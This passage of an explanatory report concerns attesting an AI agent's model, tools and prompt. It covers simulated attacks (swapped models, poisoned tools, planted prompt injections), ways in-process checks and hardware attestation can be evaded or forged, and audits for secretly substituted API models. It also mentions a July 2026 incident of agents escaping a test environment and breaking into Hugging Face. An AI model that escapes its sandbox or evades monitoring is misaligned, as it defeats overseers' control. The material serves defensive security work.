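| Another model replaces the registrar agent's model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A poisoned version replaces the search tool | 79 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone adds a hidden directive to the system prompt | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Advising notes contain a planted instruction | 51 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
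| Someone tells an agent to leak another office's data | 44 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Average of all 14 attacks | 43 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Attestation stopped all three attacks on the agent's composition. It made no difference against the planted instruction, as expected, because an injection leaves the model, tools and prompt unchanged. Stopping those three attacks accounts for nearly all of the rise in the average from 61% to 76%.

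The checks did little harm to normal work. Agents completed 82 of 90 harmless tasks without ATI and 83 of 90 with it. These were everyday tasks within and between offices, so the results don't show how often ATI would block an agent after a legitimate update.

All the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible next to a model call that lasts a second or more. Signatures and certificates took 151 microseconds, and attestation took 0.2. The attestation figure leaves out the prompt hash, and it is so small because ATI doesn't hash any weights. Some of the agent models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are available only through a provider, so ATI can compare their names but not their files.

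### Why the swapped model went unnoticed

In the model-replacement attack, the registrar's agent ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of its approved model. The request was harmless, and nothing in the task could have revealed that the office had approved a different model, so GPT-3.5-Turbo carried it out. The attack counted as successful because an unapproved model had handled the request.

None of the earlier checks covers the model, so the 0% follows almost directly from the definition. A more capable or more cautious replacement model would presumably have scored 0% too.

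The models could sometimes stop the other two composition attacks without any help. When a poisoned search tool returned false content with an instruction to leak data, they stopped the attack in 79% of trials. When the attacker edited the system prompt instead, they stopped only 27% of attacks. Developers train models to follow the system prompt, which may explain part of the difference, although the two attacks also tried to make the models do different things.

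A model swap can do damage later even if the new model answers today's requests well. The 52% average for prompt injection covers a range from 0% on two models to 93% on another. Suppose the registrar's office had tested and approved the model that stopped 93% of injections, and a contractor replaced it with one that stopped none. The office would notice nothing until somebody sent a planted instruction. Attestation can keep the more resistant model in place, though it can't recognise the instruction itself.

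### What the percentages depend on

The agent models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly small models from 2024. Newer models might refuse more of the attacks, which would make the benefit of attestation look smaller for the poisoned tool and the edited prompt. The tested models' age matters much less for the 100% results, because comparing two hashes gives the same result whichever model is used.

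For the same reason, 75 trials show little more here than a handful would have. Repetition is useful for testing a model that refuses only some of the time, but a program that compares two different hashes will find them different every time.

For the edited prompt and two certificate attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran trials only without defences and with the check meant to stop the attack. They inferred the table's other entries for these attacks from how the checks work. The 27% just before attestation is therefore carried over from the trials without defences. This is reasonable, since a signature check has no effect on an edited prompt, but the averages mix measured and inferred values. For the 11 attacks that they ran at every step, the average rose from 40% to 80%.

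That average also depends on the choice of attacks. Most of the 14 have a check designed for them, and including more kinds of prompt injection would have lowered the average.

Four of the five judges were also among the tested models, so a model could grade its own transcripts. The judges agreed on 96% of votes, and the overlap hardly matters when a program has refused a request outright, but it could matter more where the judges had to decide whether an agent had resisted an instruction. In the trials without defences, and in those with only the signature check, three of the models sometimes returned empty replies, which the judges may have scored. Results for attacks that no check targeted moved by 10 to 25 points between steps, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. The 19-point gain for the poisoned tool is within that range, but unlike those shifts it has a known cause, and it brought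 the result to 100%.

A more important limit is that the simulation checks only the first agent a request reaches. Nguyen and Husain sent attacks of this type directly to the office concerned, so ATI examined the registrar's swapped agent. If the request had arrived through the agent that handles outside contact, ATI would have checked that agent and passed the request on to the registrar's agent without checking it.

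### A pipeline with real tool calls

Zhou tested the skills manifest, the hashed list of an agent's tools, in a working research assistant. A coordinating agent directs four others that research, analyse, write and review, all using real calls to Claude. A run takes about a minute and includes seven tool calls that the scheme checks.

Zhou staged seven attacks, and the scheme detected all of them. Three concern composition:

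- The research agent acquires a tool that isn't in its manifest.
- Someone replaces the code of one of its tools, which changes the manifest's hash.
- The analysis agent runs Claude Haiku 4.5, although its certificate names Claude Sonnet 4.

Zhou's tool check hashes the code, so it is stricter than ATI's simulated check, which compares only the tool's module and function names. If an employee edited the search tool but kept both names, only Zhou's check would detect the change.

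Of the other four attacks, two abused the right to delegate work and one altered the log. In the fourth, the analysis agent declared the correct model but returned text that an attacker had supplied, and all the composition checks passed. Zhou caught this only afterwards, by running the declared model again on the stored input and finding that the two texts had nothing in common.

A swapped model could go undetected in the same way. The scheme detected Haiku because the agent's declared model didn't match its certificate. An agent that ran Haiku but reported Sonnet would have passed, and Zhou lists such a swap as undetected when nobody can rerun the model.

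The scheme raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, which contained 630 tool calls. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3% of runs. Verifying the certificates took 97 microseconds, and comparing the manifest's hash took less than one. Zhou also ran pipelines of 10 and 20 agents, but with simulated tools and only to measure the overhead, which rose from about 7 milliseconds for five agents to 30 for 20.

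Zhou tried nine further attacks as unit tests, short programs that feed a prepared input to the checking code. According to Zhou, these tests show that the algorithms are correct, but not that they resist real attackers. The same is true of ATI's results for composition.

### Tools that check actions or report changes

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the best-known free package in this area, mainly checks what an agent does. According to *Securing MCP: A Control Plane for Agent Tool Execution* (2026), the toolkit evaluates each tool call against written rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks for approval. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the agent reads them. Microsoft reports that evaluating the rules adds less than a millisecond per call.

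The article's main security figure comes from a test without the toolkit. Microsoft sent 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, to agents that had only written safety instructions, and measured a violation rate of 26.67%. Microsoft interprets this as more than one in four hostile prompts succeeding, which would be 12 of the 45. The result is a good argument against relying on instructions, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the toolkit stops. None of the reported results involves a swapped component. Nguyen and Husain note that the project says it hasn't yet published a success rate for attacks against its enforcement layer.

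Rules about single actions also have gaps. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, or a harmful sequence of individually permitted actions. For example, if the registrar's agent may read records and send email, it can leak the records using only those two permissions.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a package that comes closer to checking composition. It hashes 18 fields of an agent's configuration, including the system prompt, tools, model and access level. If the hash changes, the package lists and records the differences and flags them for an operator to review. After the November prompt edit, the registrar would have seen a readable message about one changed line. The package does not cover changes in the provider's model or in the documents an agent retrieves.

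KYA detected 89% of 1,200 hostile probes, but this doesn't measure how well it detects altered configurations. The probes came from PyRIT and Garak, which mostly test how a system responds to hostile prompts. The evidence on composition is more basic, showing that the function that detects changes works with four kinds of database. Quadri rates the Microsoft toolkit's coverage of configuration changes as partial, though this is one developer's opinion of a rival.

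### Whether the checker gets the true value

A fingerprint check can fail because the comparison is faulty or because the value it receives is false. If a false value always matches the approved one, which is what an attacker would aim for, the chance of stopping an unauthorised change is:

```
P(stopped) = P(checker gets the true value) × P(mismatch found | true value)
```

In the ATI experiment, the fingerprint comparison detected 100% of the changes made in all three composition attacks. By design, the simulated attackers changed the agent but never the report about it, so every reported fingerprint was accurate. If real attackers could falsify the fingerprint in 40% of cases, the check would stop at most 60% of changes, even with a perfect comparison.

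Nguyen and Husain's check runs in the same process as the agent, so the two share memory. They write that the check can detect changes made by ordinary software but can't guarantee anything against an attacker who controls the host, the machine on which the agent runs. Their simulation also contains no signed measurement, because no separate, untrusted party produces one.

They also describe ATI as running outside the agent's model, and both descriptions are correct. Text in a student's letter can't make a Python function skip a comparison, but malicious code inside the process can defeat the check by overwriting the approved value or replacing the function.

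Microsoft's toolkit has the same arrangement. It attaches to the extension points of existing agent software, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents (Microsoft, 2026). A Microsoft article from May 2026 describes the checks and the audit log as running in the same process as the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026) objects that a compromised agent could therefore change the rules, skip the check or call a tool directly. Although the paper promotes a competing system, its criticism follows from the design Microsoft describes. KYA doesn't address this problem because it assumes a trusted operator.

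In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, an organisation checks its own agent, but with the package they released, the organisation that receives a request can check the caller's agent. The caller's certificate authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. The caller's host then attaches a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiver compares the two. Nguyen and Husain credit this exchange with stopping the three composition attacks, but their percentages come from the simulation, and they didn't run the attacks against the package.

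Moving the comparison to the receiver protects it from the caller's software, but the measurement still comes from the caller's host. Nguyen and Husain concede that the package can't detect a false report from a compromised host. The approved values also come from the caller's side, so a dishonest partner could approve one prompt, run another and report the approved hash, and the receiver would find a match. The package is therefore better suited to catching changes that the partner organisation didn't want.

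The check's value to the registrar's office depends on what each person can alter. The table applies ATI's simulated check to the office's agent. Nguyen and Husain tested attacks like those in rows one, two and six, and the other results follow from the design.

| Change at the registrar's office | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee edits the system prompt | Blocked | The hash differs |
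| A contractor selects another model in the settings | Blocked | The model's name differs |
| A supplier edits a tool but keeps its module and function name | Passes | The check compares only those names |
| A provider changes the model behind an unchanged name | Passes | The name still matches |
| Malicious code in the agent's process alters the approved values | Passes | The check compares against false values |
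| A student's letter contains instructions | Passes | No measured part has changed |

The check is worth having even on an unprotected server, because the changes it blocks are probably common and include honest mistakes as well as attacks. The office could strengthen it by hashing the tool's code, running the measuring program under an account that the agent can't use, and keeping the approved values on the gateway. A hijacked agent would then have to break out of its own account before it could falsify a measurement. The server's administrator could still replace the measuring program.

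## What does measuring inside protected hardware add, and what can break it?

An administrator who replaces the measuring program on the registrar's server can make the replacement report the September digests no matter what the server is running. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor takes the measurement and signs it with a key that the administrator can't read. The administrator can still start a different program, but doing so changes the signed measurement.

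Nguyen and Husain's check depended on receiving the true value, and measuring inside protected hardware makes that more likely. The size of the improvement depends on how much of the agent the measurement covers and how hard it is to extract the signing key from the chip.

### Measuring a whole agent in the cloud

Suppose the university moves the registrar's agent to a rented cloud server. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a design for this case. Omega assumes that a hostile cloud operator controls the host's operating system, network and storage. It also treats the agent's code, model, adapters and prompts as untrusted until it has measured them.

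Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels, which AMD's SEV-SNP enforces inside the machine. Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine would be the simplest arrangement, but each machine takes about 18 seconds to boot, and an AMD server supports only about 500 of them.

| Level | What runs there | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | A small monitor containing a software version of a TPM | Everything in the virtual machine |
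| 1 | Platform software for storage and the GPU, and an orchestrator that launches agents and checks their actions | Agents' memory, but not the monitor's |
| 2 (lowest) | The agents, and the service that runs the model | Its own memory; networks and storage only through level 1 |

The software checks shared memory with the agent, but in Omega the processor blocks an agent's attempt to write to the orchestrator's memory.

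The hardware starts the chain of measurements by measuring the monitor before the virtual machine launches. The software TPM then records the firmware and the kernel as they load. This is stricter than an ordinary measured boot because the boot stops if either one differs from reference values stored in the monitor.

Next, the platform software requests a signed report from the GPU, an Nvidia H100, and sets up an encrypted channel to it. The GPU rejects requests that arrive outside this channel, including any from the host. When the university's gateway first connects, it sends a nonce and receives a report signed by AMD's security processor. This report contains the launch measurement, the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the connection's temporary public key. The gateway can therefore check that the AMD report belongs with this GPU report and this connection, which also prevents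 a relay from another machine.

Hashing everything again for each request would be too slow, so Omega uses what Bodea and colleagues call *differential attestation*. It measures the platform once. When someone first calls an application, Omega measures the agent, model, adapters and the provider's rules for the agent, and keeps the digests in protected memory. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's rules and the result, and combines these with the stored digests in a new report. The times are averages over 100 runs:

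```
everything:      8.3 s (platform) + 15.6 s (model) + 1.6 s (agent) + 0.2 s (input, output) = 25.7 s
later requests:  0.2 s (input, output)

1,000 requests, measuring everything each time:  about 7 hours
1,000 requests, differential:                    25.5 s + 1,000 × 0.2 s = under 4 minutes
```

The report on each request also covers the input and the output, which the registrar's September fingerprint had to leave out. Whoever sent a message can hash it and compare the result with the report. If a lecturer later disputes a grade change, the university can show which input led to which output, and which model and agent were used.

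However, the stored digests date from the first call. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component doesn't change after Omega validates it, and they explicitly don't defend against later compromise. The protected memory keeps the cloud's administrator from changing the agent after launch, but an attacker who exploits a bug in the agent's own code can still change it, so that Omega's stored digest no longer matches.

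They also list attestation as the defence against a backdoor in the model, which is only partly right. Attestation reveals if the model was replaced with a backdoored copy, but not if the provider's original contains a backdoor.

### What the Omega tests support

Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to check the attestation protocol. They showed that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result, and an attacker on the network knows neither the request nor the answer. The proof assumes that the attestation of the processor and the GPU works, and the design does not cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory traffic.

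Omega's working prototype lacks the isolation between privilege levels that the design includes, and Bodea and colleagues also tested it without the trusted boot. They measured about 0.01 milliseconds per switch between levels and estimated that all the switches would add at most 0.03% to the time an agent needs. Nobody has tried to break out of the levels in Omega. Compared with unprotected containers (a common, lightweight way of packaging software), the prototype took 36% longer per step on average, excluding the time for measurements.

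Omega's orchestrator also checks each tool call and each message to another agent against written rules. The tests used planted instructions meant to make agents leak data, repeat a purchase, open forbidden files, use privileged tools or alter a payment. The rules reduced the success rate from between 90% and 100%, depending on the type of attack, to zero, though for altered payments this assumes that the user notices the wrong amount and refuses to confirm it. Bodea and colleagues wrote each rule for an attack they already knew, so the results show that the rules work as written, but an unforeseen attack could still succeed.

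Blocking the harmful call didn't fully restore the agent's accuracy. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, made the correct tool call in 99% of cases normally, in 71.2% with a planted instruction in its context, and in 81% when the rules were also active. For the registrar, this could mean that a planted letter no longer changes a grade but still causes the agent to mishandle about one appeal in five.

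The hardware contributes only indirectly to this result. A measurement can show that the rule-checking program is the approved one, and the isolation should keep the agent from tampering with it.

### Proving that one filter ran

Omega requires the whole agent to be in its registry. A supplier that treats its prompt and code as trade secrets may prefer to have only the public part measured, as Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Many developers advertise one, but a customer can't see whether it is switched on.

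The developer loads an open-source wrapper program, which contains the guardrail's code and settings, into a TEE. The TEE measures the wrapper, and only afterwards does the wrapper load the developer's private agent as secret input. All the agent's messages then pass through the wrapper. When it returns an answer, it can attach a signed document with two values:

```
m = measurement of the wrapper program
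d = Hash(x, r)      x = the user's message,  r = the answer
```

The user computes m from the published code and d from the conversation, then checks the signature. If both values match, the published wrapper produced this answer to this message. A developer can also choose to hash only r, but a dishonest developer could then present a guarded answer to one question as the answer to another.

The TEE doesn't measure the agent, so the supplier could replace the registrar's agent at any time without changing m. In the tests, the agent's model was GPT-5.1, which ran at an outside provider. The guardrail's model also ran elsewhere. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a small model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, through OpenRouter, the forwarding service that Krishna and Jain also used. The document therefore proves that the wrapper was programmed to ask OpenRouter for Llama Guard's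 verdict and to act on the reply, but the only evidence of which model replied is again a provider's declaration.

The wrapper can at least check that it has reached the real OpenRouter, and because its code is public, anyone can see which services it calls. Running Llama Guard inside the protected area would remove this dependence on an outside service but would need a bigger machine.

To test whether verification detects tampering, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, one byte of the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times. Verification correctly failed every time. They didn't test replacing the model behind the OpenRouter name, a change the signed document couldn't have revealed.

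Their other measurements are more informative:

| | With proof | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s |
| Answer, in the same test | 2.8 s | 2.1 s |
| Fact-checking guardrail | 20.4 s | 16.0 s |
| Answer, in the same test | 2.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Signing the document | 0.1 s | – |
| Server, per hour | $0.192 | $0.0104 |

The slowdown ranged from 25% to 38%, though these percentages are approximate because answer times varied a great deal between requests. The server cost 18.5 times as much, about $138 a month instead of $7.50, mainly because the protected area has to hold a complete small operating system in memory. A university would hardly notice the difference, but it might matter to someone who runs a free chatbot as a hobby.

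The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem. Llama Guard missed 46% of unsafe messages (a recall of 0.54), and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe (a precision of 0.59). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.56. A customer could therefore hold a valid proof that the guardrail had examined an answer, even if the answer was unsafe and the guardrail had missed it.

A malicious developer can improve on those odds by privately testing wordings against the public guardrail until one gets past it. The private agent might also exploit a bug to run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private agent to prompts, which can't execute anything. They also warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

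The root of trust is also different here, because Jin and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, in which Amazon's virtualisation software does the measuring. Trusting Amazon is reasonable when the customer distrusts the agent's developer, who is only a tenant on Amazon's machines. If Amazon had developed the agent, its signed measurement would still be a self-declaration.

### Public logs

The registrar's office knows which composition it approved, but an iPhone user has no such list and no way to make one. For Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024 to handle requests too large for the phone's own model, Apple therefore records the measurement of every production software image in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. It also publishes the images so that outside researchers can inspect them. The phone encrypts a request only for servers that can attest to running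 an image in the log.

Apple makes the chips, writes the server software and writes the program on the phone that checks it, so the log is the main protection against Apple itself. The log makes it difficult for Apple to secretly connect one person's phone to a server running special software, because that software's image would have to appear in the public log, but it doesn't prevent Apple from releasing harmful software. The registrar's supplier could publish the fingerprint of each release in the same way, and its customers could then check that they all receive the same agent.

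Much of the industry's interest in protected hardware is about secrecy. In confidential inference, a provider decrypts a customer's message only inside a TEE, so that its own staff can't read it. Jin and colleagues cite Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Confidential inference via trusted virtual machines*, as an example of using TEEs to keep inputs and weights secret. Keeping them secret doesn't show the customer which model ran unless the evidence also includes a digest of the weights.

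### Records that travel with the agent

A gateway that deals with agents from several suppliers may receive evidence in several formats. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). It builds on existing standards, and a TRACE record is an Entity Attestation Token with a fixed set of claims.

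*TRACE v0.1* (2026), a developer preview, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. One signature covers the whole record, but the record's fields depend on different people and programs.

| Field | Content of the sample | Who or what has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | A measurement from a machine with AMD SEV-SNP | The processor |
| Model | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of the weights | Whoever hashed the weights |
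| Policy | A hash of the rules, and the mode "enforce" | The software that applies the rules |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Whoever labelled the data |
| Tool transcript | A hash, and a count of three calls | The software that records the calls |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | The verifier |

Some fields can't be independently verified, although the preview describes them all that way. No chip can determine whether data is confidential. A customer who calls Claude over the internet can't hash the model, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. The model digest would have to come from Anthropic, and unless Anthropic attested its own servers, it would be a declaration inside a hardware-signed record. The value in the sample may be a placeholder. The sample also has no separate field for the system prompt.

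OPAQUE (2026) claims more for TRACE than the format can deliver alone. Its chief executive says TRACE lets customers prove what models and agents "actually did". The company cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. But a transcript of tool calls contains only the calls that pass through the recording software. If an agent got around that software, as those agents got out of their test environment, the transcript would have no entry for what it did outside. OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the claim and presents no independent test of TRACE to support it.

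Its popularity is equally hard to judge. The Linux Foundation reports almost 135,000 downloads of the software within ten weeks, but automated build systems also download packages, often many times a day. It is also unclear which organization hosts the project. The Linux Foundation's announcement and Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification* (2026) name the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) withdrew that statement after learning that both the foundation and OPAQUE had deleted all mentions of the coalition from their announcements.

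A record of what an agent did must be firmly linked to the hardware report, since an operator could otherwise attach a genuine report to a false record. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tests one way to do this. The software hashes the recorded outcome of an action, combines the digest with the verifier's nonce and places the result in the caller-data field of a TPM quote. The TPM then signs the outcome and the state of the machine together.

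In Sokolov's four test cases, the verifier accepted a valid quote, detected a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old quote and a valid quote presented with a forged outcome. The TPM was a software emulator, the action record was invented, and a made-up digest stood in for the model. The experiment therefore shows only that the link works, which is all Sokolov claims.

The verdict separately covers whether somebody authorised the action and whether the machine was in the approved state. Suppose the registrar's record shows a grade change that a lecturer properly approved, but the attestation quote shows an unknown model. A log alone would have shown nothing unusual. Sokolov would call the action authorised and the platform contested, and considers this combination the most interesting failure.

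Sokolov compares the agent's log to a logbook that the crew writes, and the hardware's evidence to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The comparison also fits in a way Sokolov doesn't pursue, because a flight recorder stays inside the operator's aircraft, so its value depends on how well the seal resists someone with tools and time.

### When the signing key leaves the chip

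In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected environments of current servers. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the machine to attach a device between the processor and its memory. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers built theirs for less than $1,000 and extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. In some cases these included the attestation keys of fully updated machines that the vendors' systems rated as trustworthy.

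A stolen attestation key is worse for a verifier than stolen data, because whoever has the key can forge evidence on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements. The quote passed Intel's verification with the highest rating, "UpToDate".

The registrar's gateway would have rejected those measurements because they aren't on its list of authorised values, but the attacker could just as easily have written the authorised values, which aren't secret. The attacker can also sign the gateway's new nonce, which makes the evidence fresh, and include the current connection's temporary key, which makes the evidence seem to belong to that connection. The false fingerprint then passes every check that the gateway can make on the evidence itself.

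A second manufacturer's chip in the server adds less protection than one would hope. With the extracted keys, the researchers could run AI workloads without any protection while still passing the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs. The processor's TEE checks the GPU's report, so once an attacker can imitate that TEE, a genuine GPU report no longer shows that the work runs on a protected GPU.

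TEE.fail came a few weeks after two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on servers with an older type of memory. The table compares these three attacks with two weaknesses that can be exploited without physical access.

| Attack | Access needed | Assumption that failed | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp (2023) | Control of the host's software | The host can't undo changes to an AMD guest's memory | Update |
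| Flaw in AMD's microcode check (2025) | Administrator rights on the host | Only AMD can supply the processor's internal code | Update |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Memory hardware behaves honestly | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Intel SGX's attestation key stays secret | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | The keys stay secret on newer memory, in TDX and SEV-SNP | Out of scope |

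The two software attacks defeat the protection a TEE is meant to provide against a hostile host, but they are easier to deal with than TEE.fail because the vendor can issue an update. The signed evidence includes firmware versions, so a verifier can refuse machines that haven't installed the update. This doesn't work against TEE.fail, which succeeded on machines that were already up to date.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel explicitly excludes attacks on the connection between processor and memory from what TDX protects against. For that reason Intel assigned no vulnerability number, and it says a microcode update can't repair the memory encryption. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no firmware update. A vulnerable server will presumably stay vulnerable until somebody replaces it.

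The vendors' position is consistent, since they had already excluded physical attacks, but customers may have understood the promise more broadly. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that cloud services, AI companies and defence contractors rely on these products, which come with the assurance that data stays safe even if the operating system is completely compromised. That assurance covers an intruder who breaks in over the network. The researchers' own page, *TEE.fail*, starts from the concerns of people who upload data to remote servers they don't control, and the owner of such a server has physical access to the hardware.

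### Trust in the chip makers

Customers must trust a chip's manufacturer even if nobody attacks the chip. If the manufacturer certified a key held outside any chip, whether by mistake, under government pressure or through theft by an employee, whoever held the key could forge evidence, as the TEE.fail researchers could. Customers would have no way of noticing. According to Sokolov, they must also trust the verifier to be independent.

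For a university, trusting AMD instead of its own employees is a fairly good trade. AMD has no interest in the registrar's grades and would lose a great deal of business if customers caught it issuing false certificates, while an employee with access to the prompt file may have a relative enrolled at the university. A foreign ministry that buys American processors might be less willing to trust AMD.

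Even if the chip is sound, tenants must also trust the cloud provider's software. Thijsman and colleagues observe that providers don't always reveal evidence for the whole software stack, so tenants can often see little of the code that runs inside their own virtual machine. If nobody outside the provider can read the firmware, its digest shows only that it is the usual firmware. The researchers report that, for this reason, recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies and others treat open-source firmware and standard attestation protocols as preconditions for checking a provider independently.

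### Who can open the case

Whether the hardware is good enough depends mostly on who has physical access to the server and whether that is the party under examination.

| Situation | Who can touch the server | Is hardware attestation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The university rents from a large cloud and distrusts the agent's supplier | The cloud's staff | Yes, if the university trusts the cloud's physical security |
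| The university runs its own server and fears hacked accounts or edited prompts | A few of its own technicians | Mostly, with a locked server room |
| A regulator wants the university to prove what its own server runs | The university | No, unless someone else guards the machine |
| An online network accepts machines from strangers | Each machine's owner | No |

A remote customer of a large cloud is well protected, because the agent's supplier, other tenants and network intruders can attack only through software, which TEEs are built to resist. A cloud technician could in principle attach a device to the right server, but would have to find it among many thousands, avoid being seen, and risk losing their job or going to prison.

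The reverse is true when the machine's owner has to convince somebody else. A university that wanted to hide a changed agent from a regulator would have physical access to the server, and the equipment described in TEE.fail is within any department's budget. The regulator would need another form of assurance, such as tamper-evident seals that its inspectors check, or a server in a data centre that the university can't enter. Assurance is hardest in networks of strangers, such as blockchain networks, where anonymous operators may contribute machines. For this reason, the researchers demonstrated the attack by using the forged evidence against test versions of two blockchain services.

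The registrar's office can also protect itself against keys extracted from other people's chips. Each attestation key belongs to one processor, so a key extracted from a second-hand server can forge evidence only for that server. A gateway that accepts any genuine AMD chip can be fooled by anyone who extracts a key from one. The office can instead record its own processor's identity at installation, as it can with a TPM, and set the gateway to accept evidence only from that processor. An attacker would then have to get to that server, which is in the university's locked room.

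## What can be checked when the model runs behind someone else's interface?

Many agents run on their owner's server but send their text to a model hosted by another company. If the registrar's agent works this way, the gateway can still get measurements of its prompt, tools and settings, but nobody at the university can hash the weights. The provider could serve the model from a trusted execution environment and include a digest of the weights in the evidence. If it doesn't, four weaker checks remain.

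| Check | What the provider has to supply | What it detects | How a provider can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test on outputs | Ordinary access | A different model, and some compressed copies | Give the auditor the real model, or substitute rarely |
| Replay of recorded requests | Repeatable output, sometimes with the random seed | Text that the declared model wouldn't have produced | Deviate rarely, or change only a few characters |
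| Cryptographic proof | A commitment to the weights, and a proof for each answer checked | Use of other weights | Deviate on answers that nobody asks it to prove |
| Signed receipt | A signature on a record of each request | Later changes to the record | Sign a false record |

### Statistical tests on outputs

A two-sample test compares two sets of data and estimates how often so large a difference would arise if both sets came from the same source. Here one set contains the provider's answers, and the other contains answers from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways of doing this, including a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

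```
k(x, x′) = number of positions at which answers x and x′ have the same token
MMD²(P, Q) = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q
```

P stands for the trusted copy and Q for the provider. If both run the same model, two answers from different sources are on average as similar as two from the same source, and the total is zero. Samples vary, so the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and recalculates the total each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ. An honest provider therefore triggers a false alarm about 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when the provider has substituted something.

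A provider can weaken the test by sending only a fraction f of requests to a substitute S. The difference then shrinks with the square of that fraction:

```
Q = (1 − f) P + f S    →    MMD²(P, Q) = f² × MMD²(P, S)
f = 0.2                →    4% of the full difference
```

Cai and colleagues tried this with two Llama models of 70 billion parameters, using copies compressed to 8 bits per weight as the substitutes. When the compressed copy produced 20% of the answers, the power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, so an alarm was no longer evidence of substitution. With smaller models, the power was usually near 5% even when the compressed copy produced every answer.

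An 8-bit copy substituted for the original model is particularly hard to detect because the two behave so similarly. Text classifiers that reportedly distinguish different models with about 98% accuracy scored around 50% at telling the copy from the original, no better than chance. Benchmark scores didn't help much either. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and a compressed copy scored 77.84%. A provider can also recognise a benchmark's published questions and send only those to the real model.

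A model's token probabilities are much more revealing, but the provider decides whether to disclose them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed 11 services, four of which, including Anthropic's, disclosed none. They concluded that no software-only method is both widely applicable and reliable against a determined provider.

### The rank-based test

Two months later, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that is harder for a provider to recognise. The auditor takes 100 ordinary questions from real chat logs, sends each one to the provider once, and generates 100 answers to each on a local copy of the model. Every answer then gets a score for how predictable its words are to the local copy. (At each step, the most likely next token has rank 1, the next most likely has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average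 logarithm of these ranks.)

The auditor then finds where the provider's answer falls among the local ones:

```
r = (local scores below the provider's + U × number of ties) ÷ 100
U = a random number between 0 and 1, which breaks ties
```

If the provider's answer scores higher than 37 of the local answers and ties with none, r is 0.37. When both models are the same, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the 100 values should be spread evenly. A different model makes them cluster. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. With the values sorted from lowest to highest, it computes:

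```
ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²        n = 100 questions
```

Zhu and colleagues gave both tests the same budget of 100 calls to the provider and varied the share of substituted answers from 0% to 100%. The table shows the average power over that range. A useless test would score about 0.05, because it would raise an alarm 5% of the time whatever the provider did.

| Claimed model | What the provider really ran | Rank-based test | MMD |
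|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit copy | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit copy | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit copy | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit copy | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.090 |
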